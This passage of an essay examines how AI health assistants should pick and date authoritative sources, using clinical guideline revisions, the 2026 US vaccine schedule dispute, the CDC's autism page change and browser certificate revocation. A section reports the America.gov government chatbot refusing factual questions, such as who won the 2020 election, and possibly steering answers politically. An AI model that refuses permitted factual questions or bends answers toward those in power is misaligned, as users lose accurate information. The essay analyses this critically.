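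Part of the remaining error probably comes from the length of the articles. On a separate set of 3,200 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance 92.4% of the time when it had the full article and 96.2% when it had only the relevant section. The full text also contains advice for other patients and other stages of the disease, which can distract a model. Finding the right article is also hard when the patient has no diagnosis yet. The same model picked the right article by title in 97.3% of treatment cases, but in only 56.1% of cases where it had to diagnose the patient.

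The results are limited because Gemini models both wrote the cases and graded the answers, and doctors did not separately check the grading on the regional and revision tests. Both editions also come from the same publisher and mainly reflect medicine in wealthy countries, so the models may do worse on guidance from elsewhere.

### "Follow current guidance" for one patient

Suppose a health assistant has the rule "follow current guidance", and a 57-year-old American man with mildly raised blood pressure (stage 1 hypertension in American guidelines) asks whether he needs medicine for it. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe how the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association changed their advice for such patients in 2025. The old guideline recommended drugs if a patient's ten-year cardiovascular risk was 10% or more, calculated with a set of equations from 2013. The new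 one uses a different calculator, PREVENT, and a threshold of 7.5%.

The man's risk is 8.4% on PREVENT and 8.1% on the old equations. The old guideline recommends only changes to his habits, such as diet and exercise, while the new one also recommends a drug. An assistant that answers from memory may well give him the old advice, which sounds sensible and cautious, and he would have no reason to doubt it.

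A partly updated answer is harder to spot. The table adds an invented second patient, a woman whose risk is 7.9% on the old equations and 6% on PREVENT. It shows whether each combination calls for starting a drug now.

| Calculator and threshold | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Old equations, 10% | No | No |
| PREVENT, 10% | No | No |
| Old equations, 7.5% | Yes | Yes |
| PREVENT, 7.5% (current) | Yes | No |

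An assistant that combined the new threshold with the old equations would give the man the right advice by luck but recommend a drug to the woman too early. A company that tested its update only on patients like the man would miss the error.

The rule's wording doesn't resolve any of this, because "current guidance" doesn't specify an issuing body or a country. Who is entitled to issue the guidance can also be disputed, as with the US childhood vaccine schedule. A better rule would name the two American organizations for patients treated in the United States and a different source for each other country the assistant serves. As with travel warnings, software would fetch the current text, but in this case only the section on stage 1 hypertension. Ordinary code could then run the calculator and compare the result with the threshold.

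The assistant would tell the man what the guideline recommends, give its year and suggest that he discuss treatment with his doctor. Doctors often have good reasons to depart from a guideline, for example when a patient has several illnesses or doesn't want another daily pill.

### When the older version is the right one

A hospital might ask an AI system in 2026 to review an operation from November 2024. Huang and colleagues describe a case that fits, in which a patient had a 3.5-centimeter lung tumor that had spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the chest but no further. The lung cancer staging manual in use through 2024 classified this as stage IIIA, and drug treatment followed by surgery was an expected option. The next edition, which took effect on January 1, 2025, classifies the same cancer as stage IIIB, which doctors commonly treat with chemotherapy and radiation without surgery.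 A system that applied current guidance would criticize the surgeons for breaking a rule that was not yet in force.

Using the newest document that existed at the time would not be enough either. A journal article on the proposed new edition had already appeared in 2024, so the system could see that it predated the operation and wrongly apply it. Dates in titles can also mislead. The Korean obesity society's 2024 guideline appeared in a journal article published in 2025. The saved copy of each version should therefore record when that version took effect and when the next one replaced it.

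The system also needs the text of past guidelines, since GPT-5 answered only 37.73% of questions about them correctly from memory. The company should keep superseded versions separate from the collection the assistant searches for current patients.

Sometimes one patient's case requires both the old and current versions of a guideline. The 2024 European Association of Urology guideline suggested considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced urinary tract cancer. The 2025 guideline dropped that advice after the drug lost its US approval for this use. A reviewer should judge a prescription from 2024 by the 2024 guideline. But if the patient is still taking the drug and asks whether to continue, the assistant should answer from the current guideline.

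## The dispute over the US childhood vaccine schedule

The source of the official US childhood vaccine schedule was in dispute throughout 2026, unlike the sources of the lung cancer and blood pressure guidelines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes a schedule of the vaccines children should get and when. In January the CDC cut its schedule sharply. Pediatricians then published a broader schedule, a court suspended the CDC's cut, and the President issued his own list. An AI health assistant with the rule "follow the official vaccine schedule" would have had to work out which of these the rule referred to.

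### How one schedule became several

The CDC has long based its schedule on the advice of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts founded in 1964. The committee votes on recommendations, and the CDC's director adopts or rejects them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees both the CDC and the committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccines, has headed HHS since 2025.

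Most of the changes under Kennedy have moved vaccines from one label to another. Doctors give a "routine" vaccine by default unless there is a medical reason not to. Under "shared clinical decision-making", the doctor and the parents decide for each child. A third label covers vaccines recommended only for children at high risk.

Federal judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes most of the events up to March, when he suspended the cut.

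| Date | Event | Effect on the federal schedule |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2025 | Kennedy orders the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children | The CDC moves them from routine to shared decision-making |
| June 9, 2025 | Kennedy dismisses all 17 members of the committee | None directly |
| December 2025 | The new committee votes 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination to parents if the mother tests negative | The CDC adopts the change |
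| January 5, 2026 | The CDC's acting director cuts the schedule without the committee | Routine vaccinations fall from 17 to 11 |
| January 26, 2026 | The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) publishes its own 2026 schedule | None |
| March 16, 2026 | Murphy suspends the January cut, 13 appointments to the committee and the new committee's votes | The earlier recommendations apply again |
| May 29, 2026 | President Trump tells the CDC and the committee to review the schedule | None |
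| August 10, 2026 | Trump issues his own recommendations | None |
| October 6, 2026 | An appeals court hears arguments about the 13 appointments | None |

The January cut followed Trump's request to compare the American schedule with those of other wealthy countries. The CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, relied on talks with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark and on recommendations from the heads of three other federal health agencies. Vaccines against flu, hepatitis B and rotavirus were among those that lost routine status.

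The AAP's schedule covers 18 diseases. Twelve other national health organizations and 28 states endorsed it, according to AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule*. The schedule is essentially the one that the federal committee last endorsed in 2024, as Campos-Outcalt (2026) explains in *American Family Physician*. The number of endorsements indicates less about the evidence than it seems to, because the 28 states were not separately confirming a new assessment.

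The AAP and other medical groups had sued the government in July 2025. In his March order, Murphy found that they would probably show that the January cut and Kennedy's replacement of the committee were unlawful. The order is preliminary and lasts while the case continues.

The government appealed only the part about the 13 appointments, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. At the hearing in October, the court's chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, listed no ruling in late October, and no news of one had appeared by early December. A win for the government would not bring back the January schedule, but it could let Kennedy assemble a committee that votes for a similar one.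 An assistant that read only a headline such as "Court sides with Kennedy on vaccines" could easily conclude that the January schedule was back in effect.

### The newest list was not the one in force

On August 11, the newest federal document on childhood vaccines was the order the President had issued the day before, but the schedule in force was more than a year old. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reported that week that the schedule remained as it had been in July 2025, with routine vaccines for 16 diseases. Preferring the newest official document would have given parents the wrong list, though it works fairly well for cancer guidelines. The assistant's copy of each document therefore needs to record its legal status, such as "in force" or "suspended", as well as its date.

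A model answering from memory might have done better by accident if its training data ended in mid-2025, because it would have learned something close to the schedule the court restored. But the same answers would have been out of date in February, when the January cut still applied.

A company also could not have repaired its assistant in March by loading a copy of the schedule from before Kennedy took office. Murphy's order left in place Kennedy's May 2025 change to the Covid vaccine recommendations, so a copy from January 2025 would wrongly list those vaccines as routine for healthy children. It would also lack clesrovimab, a newer product for protecting infants against the respiratory virus RSV. The new committee had voted to recommend clesrovimab in June 2025, but Murphy suspended all of the committee's votes, including this one, which the plaintiffs had not challenged. The Congressional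 Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* says it is unclear whether any federal recommendation for clesrovimab remains. The recommendation for nirsevimab, an older product for the same purpose, is still in effect.

The number of diseases doesn't reliably show which version of the schedule an assistant has. Murphy counts 17 routine vaccinations before the January cut, while Mosbergen counts 16 diseases as of July 2025, probably because Covid vaccines had already lost their routine status. The White House's fact sheet on the August order, *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), says the CDC recommended vaccines for 18 diseases. "The 18-disease schedule" on a web page could therefore refer to the CDC's schedule or the AAP's.

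### Laws that point to the committee

The government told Murphy that the schedule consists of recommendations and doesn't bind states. Taken alone, the schedule is indeed advice, like a travel warning. But Congress has written several laws that give the committee's advice legal force:

- Private insurers must cover, at no cost to the patient, immunizations that have a recommendation from the committee "in effect".
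- Medicaid must provide approved vaccines that the committee recommends.
- Veterans' health benefits include the adult vaccines on the schedule that the committee establishes.
- The Vaccines for Children program, which helps low-income children, buys vaccines for the states from a list that the committee establishes.

These live references have an extra step, because under an HHS regulation on private insurance, a recommendation takes effect only when the CDC's director adopts it. The government stressed this in *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), which describes the committee as primarily advisory. Murphy agreed that the director has a role but ruled that the director cannot act entirely apart from the committee, because Congress would then have had no reason to name the committee in the four laws. Murphy did not decide whether the director may do more than adopt or reject the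 committee's proposals.

States use the schedule to inform their school entry requirements, and can also use it in law to determine what insurers must cover and which vaccines pharmacists may give. Murphy found that people and organizations have no choice but to follow the schedule where state law requires it. He added that states risk losing a great deal of federal money if they depart from it.

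When a state health department endorses the AAP's schedule, it changes the state's advice to doctors and parents, but only the legislature can change a statute that names the federal committee.

Suppose a state's insurance law requires health plans to cover "immunizations recommended for children by the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices". The legislature could add "as of January 1, 2025". That would protect the law from anything Kennedy's committee does, but it would leave out clesrovimab and every later product. The legislature could instead add "or by the American Academy of Pediatrics", so that plans must cover a vaccine if either body recommends it. A third option is to require plans to cover whatever is on a list published by the state's own health officer.

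The second version shows why a legislature can't make the same edit in every law. In a law about pharmacists, "or" lets them offer more vaccines, which patients can decline, but in a law about school entry, it could require children to get every vaccine on either list.

### The objection to handing over the decision

Rossi found that many state courts do not let legislatures adopt future federal law in advance. The vaccine dispute shows why someone might defend that rule. A state's voters elect legislators to decide what insurers must cover and which vaccines children need for school. If legislators defer to a federal committee, they give those decisions to people whom those voters did not choose and cannot remove. In June 2025, Kennedy replaced the whole committee within days. Every state law that referred to the committee then referred to different people, although no legislature had voted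 on the change.

A legislature can amend a law whenever it dislikes the result of a live reference, so defenders of live references can argue that it keeps control. But the January cut took effect at once, while a legislature that isn't in session may need months to respond. The legislature also has to notice the change, which is harder if dozens of its laws mention the committee.

A better reply is that the legislature has already made the policy decision that plans must cover recommended vaccines, and has left only a technical question to experts. Legislators are badly placed to judge a new RSV product, and a frozen list would keep it from infants until the legislature acted. This reply assumes that the committee remains expert, but Murphy concluded that many of the new members lacked relevant experience. A law meant to defer to experts may therefore have deferred to non-experts in 2025.

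The March ruling illustrates how rule-makers give away less power through a live reference when they specify who must decide and by what procedure. Congress had named a particular committee, and a separate law requires such committees to be fairly balanced, so the plaintiffs had grounds to challenge what the government did. If the insurance law had simply referred to "vaccines recommended by the federal government", the January cut would have been much harder to attack. The protection was slow, though, as the new schedule applied for ten weeks before Murphy suspended it, and Kennedy's committee had been voting since the previous June.

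Congress also has more control over the committee than a state does. It can change the committee's membership rules or abolish it, whereas a state legislature can only stop referring to it. The objection is therefore strongest against state laws. It also applies to the AAP, because a state that replaces the committee with the AAP hands the decision to a private society that the legislature does not supervise.

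The rule "follow the CDC" is too vague for an AI assistant. The company should tell it to use the schedule that the CDC adopted after a committee vote and that no court has suspended.

### Who has the best claim to decide

The CDC has the strongest legal claim to speak for the federal government on vaccines. Congress tied insurance coverage to its recommendation process, and for decades the schedule gave doctors across the country one list to work from. The government also has a medical argument for the January cut to the schedule. It says the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and that most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through trust rather than mandates. A shorter list might persuade doubtful parents to accept the vaccines that matter most.

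That argument doesn't show that American children no longer need the other vaccines, though it might be right about trust. Campos-Outcalt notes that the announcement did not describe the method behind its "scientific assessment". He has financial ties to CSL Seqirus, a flu vaccine maker, though the journal says it has dealt with the conflict. Murphy found that the government had not answered the evidence about the risk to public health if fewer children get the vaccines it downgraded.

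The more serious problem with trusting the CDC's name alone is that an assistant told to repeat whatever the CDC publishes treats the agency's decisions as beyond review. The government's lawyer took that position in a hearing. Murphy asked, as a deliberately absurd example, whether a court could review a CDC decision to promote measles and sponsor lunches where people could catch it. The lawyer thought not, and Murphy disagreed.

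A court can settle which vaccine recommendations are legally in effect, and an assistant has to follow the court on that point. But a court is a poor source of medical advice, and Murphy did not try to give any. He wrote that he was regulating the government's procedure, not what it may say about vaccines. If the CDC had made the same cut after a proper vote by a lawful committee, he might well have let it stand.

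The President claims that voters elected him to direct the executive branch, including the CDC. In the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), he recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children and tells federal agencies to advance the list as far as the law allows. The order leaves intact the authority that other laws give to agencies, creates no enforceable rights and only advises states to review their school requirements. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) told reporters that the order does not change national vaccine policy. The order may still change that policy indirectly, because the CDC's director works for the President and could start the proper process for a new schedule.

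The AAP bases its claim on expertise and continuity. Its president, Andrew Racine, said there was no new evidence to justify major changes, and Maine's health agency, Maine CDC, knew of no change in disease trends, vaccine safety or supply. But the AAP is also a party to the lawsuit, and Kennedy accuses it of serving corporate interests. An assistant should say whose schedule it is quoting, so that parents who share Kennedy's suspicion can judge the source for themselves. Kennedy has also warned that doctors who depart from the CDC's list may lose protection from lawsuits over vaccine injuries. Murphy accepted that changes to the schedule affect doctors' liability but did not decide how much the January cut would have affected it.

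States have the clearest authority over schools, and their officials answer to the people who live under the rules. But a family that moves to another state may face different requirements, and states often take their medical advice from another organization. Maine, for example, tells doctors to follow the AAP.

### Four questions from one family

Suppose a mother in Maine asks an AI health assistant in late August 2026 about her healthy 14-month-old daughter and her five-year-old son, who is about to start kindergarten. She wants to know whether her daughter should get a Covid vaccine, whether the family's insurance will pay for it, which vaccines her son needs for school and whether a pharmacist can give him a flu shot.

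The table shows what each body could settle for her.

| Body | Medical advice | Insurance coverage | School entry | What a pharmacist may give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, with its committee | Yes, though the AAP disputes part of it | Yes, under the federal coverage laws | Only where state law refers to it | Only where state law refers to it |
| Federal court | No | Which recommendations are in effect | Only if someone challenges the state's rule | Only if someone challenges the state's rule |
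| President | Has issued a list, but outside the usual process | No | No | No |
| AAP | Yes | Not by itself | Only where state law refers to it | Only where state law refers to it |
| State | Yes, through its health department | Partly, through its own laws and programs | Yes | Yes |

None of the bodies in the table answers all four questions, so a company that had its assistant follow any one of them would be wrong about at least one question.

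**The Covid vaccine** is one of the few points on which the AAP and the federal schedule in force really disagreed that month. The AAP recommends it for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the CDC leaves the decision to parents and doctors. The assistant should tell her both positions and suggest that she talk to her daughter's doctor. Maine has advised doctors to follow the AAP.

If she had asked about measles, the assistant should have answered without mentioning the dispute. The January schedule, the restored one, the AAP's and the President's all recommend the measles vaccine for every child. They also all recommend vaccinating every child against the other ten diseases on the President's list, including polio and whooping cough. Describing all childhood vaccines as contested would mislead her more than leaving the dispute out.

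The measles vaccine comes in a combined shot with the mumps and rubella vaccines. Under the President's order, children should get three separate shots "once such products are domestically available". An assistant that left out this condition could leave a parent waiting for a product she can't get, in a year when Racine said measles cases were at a 35-year high.

**Insurance.** The AAP's recommendation does not by itself require an insurer to pay. For a plan covered by the federal rule, the assistant should check whether a recommendation from the committee is in effect. The statute does not explicitly require the recommendation to be routine, so a vaccine under shared decision-making may still qualify, and the insurer can confirm whether it does. The August order sets no rules on future coverage or costs (Patient Care Online, 2026). Maine also provides free vaccines to eligible children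 through age 18, so she might not have to pay even if the insurer refuses.

The answer would be less certain if she had a newborn and the doctor had offered clesrovimab. The assistant should then tell her that coverage is unclear and that nirsevimab still has a federal recommendation. It should not present the reading of the March order that seems more likely as fact.

For the kindergarten question, the assistant should use Maine's own list of school requirements and ignore both the 11-disease and 18-disease schedules, because a vaccine can be medically advised without being required for school. The President's order might affect this answer later, since it tells the Justice Department to support lawsuits against states over religious and medical exemptions. The school will apply Maine's current rules until a court or the legislature changes them.

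State law gives pharmacists permission to vaccinate. It may set a minimum age and may refer to the committee, the AAP or the state's own list. If it refers to the committee, the exact wording matters, because the committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and the government says the committee lacks the members it needs to issue recommendations on flu shots. A law that accepts any standing recommendation would still cover her son, since the flu vaccine was routine on the restored schedule, but a law that requires a recommendation for the current season might not. The assistant can look up the law, but it should also tell her to call the pharmacy before she takes him there.

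## Chatbots told to trust official sources

The dispute over the childhood vaccine schedule was about which vaccines the US government recommends. In November 2025 the CDC also changed its position on a factual question, whether vaccines cause autism. A chatbot told to "rely on the CDC for health information" would have had to change its answer overnight, although the evidence had not changed.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

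Until November 19, 2025, the CDC said on its website that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to Good Morning America. According to Fox News, the agency then rewrote the page to call its old position "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

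The idea that vaccines are linked to autism goes back to a fraudulent 1998 study, since retracted, of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Researchers in seven countries have since carried out more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people, according to a statement by Susan Kressly, then president of the AAP, in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Research has not found higher autism rates among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. A saved copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, apparently the old version, cites a 2014 analysis of many such studies whose title begins "Vaccines are not associated with autism".

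Kennedy's department, HHS, defended the new wording by saying that studies "have not definitively ruled out potential associations". This is true in a narrow sense, because a study comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children can only show that any difference in autism rates is smaller than a certain amount. A bigger study can lower that amount, but not to zero. The department's standard would also prevent anyone from saying that a particular food or toy does not cause autism.

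Kennedy promised in April 2025 that a large research effort would find the causes of autism by September. In August 2026 President Trump publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, but Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's research had still produced no evidence of a link.

The way the page changed was also unusual. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at HHS wrote the new text and had an employee in the acting director's office post it, without consulting the agency's specialists on autism and vaccines. Kennedy then said in an interview that he had personally ordered the change, according to Fortune (2025). Ari Brown, a pediatrician in Austin, was so surprised that she wondered whether someone had hacked the website, Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* reported. (Tampering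 by outsiders is a separate problem.)

The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee (KEYT, 2025). The page therefore contradicted itself. A chatbot whose retrieval system splits pages into short passages could have retrieved only the heading and cited the CDC for the old position, or retrieved only the next paragraph and cited the same page for the new one, missing the footnote in either case.

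Outdated copies caused errors for travel warnings and sanctions, but in this case a copy from October 2025 was more accurate than the live page. Freezing a copy still isn't a good general policy, because a company rarely knows in advance which changes it will want to keep out.

### A government chatbot with only official sources

On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask an AI chatbot about the federal government. Gounder (2026) reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the site promises "simple answers only from official government sources". The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. According to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the site mainly answers questions for now, but Trump also signed an order requiring agencies to help connect their services to it.

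Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. It got some right and some wrong. She pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

Restricting the chatbot to official sources protects users from random websites, but it also leaves out the AAP and most other critics of the autism page. The day after the CDC changed that page, CBS News found that other health agencies had not changed their pages about autism and vaccines. A chatbot that compared those pages with the CDC's could at least have told users that the government's pages contradicted each other.

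### Political answers that changed within a day

The America.gov chatbot's first answers surprised many people because they contradicted the President. Over the next day, it refused to answer some users instead. Lotz's *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (2026) and The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describe what the chatbot did.

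| Time | What users observed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, September 29 | It answered that federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome" in 2020 | The Straits Times |
| Tuesday | It contradicted Trump about the January 6 attack on the Capitol and confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii | Lotz |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | It refused to tell Lotz who won in 2020 and gave similar replies about January 6 and Obama's birthplace | Lotz |
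| Wednesday | It told one of Lotz's colleagues, in Arkansas, that Joe Biden won | Lotz |
| Wednesday | It refused to discuss fraud in 2020 but rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing official price data | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday, by late afternoon | It answered Lotz's questions again, much as it had at launch | Lotz |

Nobody outside the project knows why this happened. Legum's subtitle called the chatbot "censored", which is a claim about the cause, but users could see only the answers. The White House said the site would continue to be updated, and the agency Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails did not immediately reply.

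David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. An election question may be close to the model's limit for political content, so whether it gets an answer is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently. The site may also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, so two people can get different replies at the same moment. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be steering answers toward what the President or his party wants.

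Chance explains Wednesday's mix of answers and refusals fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for Tuesday, when several news outlets got answers. Stored answers could have made a change spread unevenly, but something else must have caused the first refusal. A new instruction, added and later withdrawn, would fit the whole table. A temporary change in which model handled political questions might fit it too. Asking the same question a hundred times an hour, each time in a fresh session, could have shown whether the refusals came at random or began and ended at a definite time.

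Whatever the cause, the promise to use only official sources did not prevent it, because that promise does not limit which questions the chatbot may refuse. In one refusal, the chatbot told Lotz that it answered only questions about government services and "official information", even though the result of a presidential election is official information. A company that wants users to be able to check its assistant should therefore publish both the sources the assistant uses and the topics it refuses to discuss.

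The first day's answers also show that a chatbot told to trust official sources does not necessarily repeat what the people in power say. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by The Straits Times, found that the chatbot generally followed government records even when they contradicted Trump. Price statistics and old election assessments are hard to rewrite overnight without anyone noticing, but a page of health advice is much easier to change, as the CDC had shown the previous November.

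### What an official source can settle

OFAC makes someone a sanctioned person by putting them on its list, so an assistant can hardly find a better source for who is on it. But the CDC can be wrong about whether vaccines cause autism, because the answer doesn't depend on what the agency publishes.

Some sources do both jobs. The federal vaccine schedule, for example, affects what insurers must cover but also expresses a medical judgment.

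A company can reasonably start by having its assistant follow the official source, including any court order that affects it, when a user asks what the law requires or what an agency recommends. When the user asks whether something is true, the assistant should treat the official source as evidence, often very good evidence, but not as conclusive. Deciding how much weight to give that evidence is difficult.

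### Reasons to defer on facts too

Deferring to official sources makes an assistant predictable. If a company's rule is to follow the CDC on health, a journalist can show that the company broke it by comparing the assistant's answer with the CDC's page. That is harder when the rule is to follow the evidence, because the company can defend almost any answer as a different reading of the studies.

Deferring to official sources also keeps the company from deciding what its chatbot treats as fact. Citizens who dislike what Kennedy did to the CDC's website can vote against the government that appointed him, ask Congress to hold hearings or sue. They have much less power over a company's instructions to its model, which they usually can't read.

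A company can also reduce errors by telling its model to defer to an official source, even one that is sometimes wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the source is wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions and the model, relying on its own judgment, would be wrong on 50. If the model overrides the source whenever they disagree, it will correct nine or ten of the source's errors but replace about 50 correct statements with false ones.

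Kennedy made the opposite case on the day America.gov launched. He said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and that officials who tell people to defer to experts would never again dominate them. He expected AI to contradict official claims about vaccines. People who trust the AAP might make the same argument for an assistant that contradicts Kennedy's CDC, so a company cannot assume giving its model more freedom will favor one political side.

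The main objection to deference is that the assistant repeats the source's mistakes. If most assistants followed the CDC on facts, one official could change what millions of parents hear by ordering an edit to one page. A parent who reads the page can at least see the asterisk and look for the footnote, but a chatbot's two-sentence summary would probably leave both out.

The invented figures also apply one average to every question, and that average is a poor guide on autism. A model can reject the CDC's new wording without relying on its own opinion, because it can cite dozens of published studies, the AAP and the CDC's own earlier position. That evidence is a much stronger reason to depart from a source than a model's general impression that the source is wrong. A company can keep deference as the default and still allow an exception when such outside evidence is available.

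A clear rule about sources also does not guarantee predictable answers. America.gov had such a rule, and its users still got different answers to the same question on the same day.

### When chatbots choose their own sources

Another problem with letting a chatbot pick its sources freely is that the people who publish the most about a treatment may be those who sell it. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells and Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy, such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's. They ran 540 queries across five locations in Europe and North America and collected 5,025 links, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

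Of those links, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments to consumers, while 3.7% led to government and other public institutions. The share of commercial links varied enormously between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about their treatments. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that did not seem to be in the stem cell business and instead offered applied behavior analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions had mentioned. By the study's percentages, about 200 links went to these clinics, slightly more than went to government and other public institutions combined. The researchers believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells just to appear in more searches.

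The study counted links and didn't measure how many answers were wrong. Stem cells are also an unusually commercial topic, and a question about high blood pressure might bring up far fewer clinics. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a chatbot free to choose its sources will naturally find the best evidence. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, was struck that chatbots presented their claims as established truth, each with "a little link to a supporting source that appears reputable".

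In an older and broader audit, from February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance and judged about half of the answers to be poor, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, so that figure is mostly of historical interest.

The Simon Fraser result supports excluding sellers more than it supports allowing only government sources. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, and a government-only rule would have removed them along with the clinics, leaving about one link in 27. Claude and Grok rarely linked to commercial sources, which suggests that a company can avoid most of them without such a strict rule. It could exclude businesses that sell the treatment in question and still let the assistant use research institutions,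 medical societies and government agencies.

### One answer about vaccines and autism

Suppose a father asks an AI health assistant on November 24, 2025, five days after the CDC changed its page, whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could give his one-year-old son autism. The boy has an appointment for the vaccine that week.

An assistant that defers to the CDC would tell him that studies have not ruled it out, and he might well cancel the appointment during a year with measles outbreaks. An assistant that ignores the CDC would correctly tell him no. But if he then looked at the CDC's website, he would find that it contradicts the assistant, and he wouldn't know why.

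A better answer gives him the evidence, the official position and the disagreement:

> No, the evidence is strongly against it. Researchers in seven countries have done more than 40 good studies, covering over 5.6 million people, and have not found that vaccinated children are more likely to be autistic. You may see something different on the CDC's website, because the CDC changed its page on November 19 to say that studies have not ruled out a link. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. says he ordered the change, and the American Academy of Pediatrics rejects it. No study can rule out every possible effect, but studies this large make a substantial one very unlikely. I'd keep the appointment, because the vaccine protects your son against measles. If he has a health problem that worries you, I'd ask his doctor about it beforehand.

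The order matters because the father needs to know first whether the vaccine is dangerous. If the assistant began with the CDC's position and then gave the AAP's at equal length, he might reasonably conclude that experts were evenly divided.

The live page alone doesn't show that it has changed, so the assistant also needs a dated copy of the old version or reliable news coverage of the change. Kennedy's order is a reason to check the new wording carefully, but it doesn't prove the wording false, since a politician could also order an agency to correct a mistake. If the assistant can't confirm who ordered a change, it should leave that detail out, because the rest of the answer doesn't depend on it.

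This is hard for the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models often abandon a correct answer when given a wrong document, and the CDC's page is a wrong document published by a government agency. But a model that has learned to doubt the CDC about autism might start doubting it about food poisoning, where the father would be better off following the advice. The assistant therefore needs a narrow condition for departing from an official statement of fact. It could depart when several expert bodies reject the statement, a large body of research contradicts it, and the agency has cited no new findings to explain its change of position.

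A company can test this by asking a model what the CDC's position is and whether vaccines cause autism, once with the old CDC page and once with the new one. The first answer should change with the page, and the second should stay the same. A model that ignores the CDC might still answer the second question correctly, so the company also needs to test cases in which an agency changed its page because of strong new research. In those cases, both answers should change.

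## Lists that cannot be reached or trusted

Sometimes a system can't reach an official source, or it receives a forged notice. Web browsers and mail servers have dealt with both problems for decades, and their history is useful for deciding whether to fail open or fail closed.

### How a browser learns that a certificate is no longer valid

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs to verify that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends the browser a certificate, a signed file that ties the website's name to a public key. Only someone with the matching private key, a secret number, can use the certificate. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name.

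A certificate may become unsafe before it expires, for example if a thief copies the private key. The authority then revokes it. Revocation doesn't change the certificate, so the browser has to learn of it some other way. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), the browser can either ask the authority about each certificate in real time or keep a frequently updated list of revoked certificates.

Live checks use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) explains that the browser sends the certificate's serial number to a server, which replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Certificate authorities also publish signed revocation lists. *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), adopted by the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, requires authorities to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. It also made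 the live service optional.

### Why browsers accept a certificate when the check fails

If the live check gets no answer, a browser can fail closed by rejecting the certificate ("hard-fail") or fail open by accepting it ("soft-fail"). In 2014 every browser failed open, according to *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on ImperialViolet, a Chrome developer's blog.

Browsers had good reasons not to fail closed when they couldn't check a certificate's status. Networks drop requests at random. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, which also needs a certificate, so a browser that failed closed could never get past the login. And if every browser failed closed, anyone who took an authority's status server offline would also block access to all the websites that depended on it.

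An attacker who wants to use a stolen key must usually be able to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then block the status check as well. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they work almost all the time except during an attack. Failing open still helps with signed programs that arrive by e-mail, because an attacker who can e-mail someone often can't interfere with that person's internet connection.

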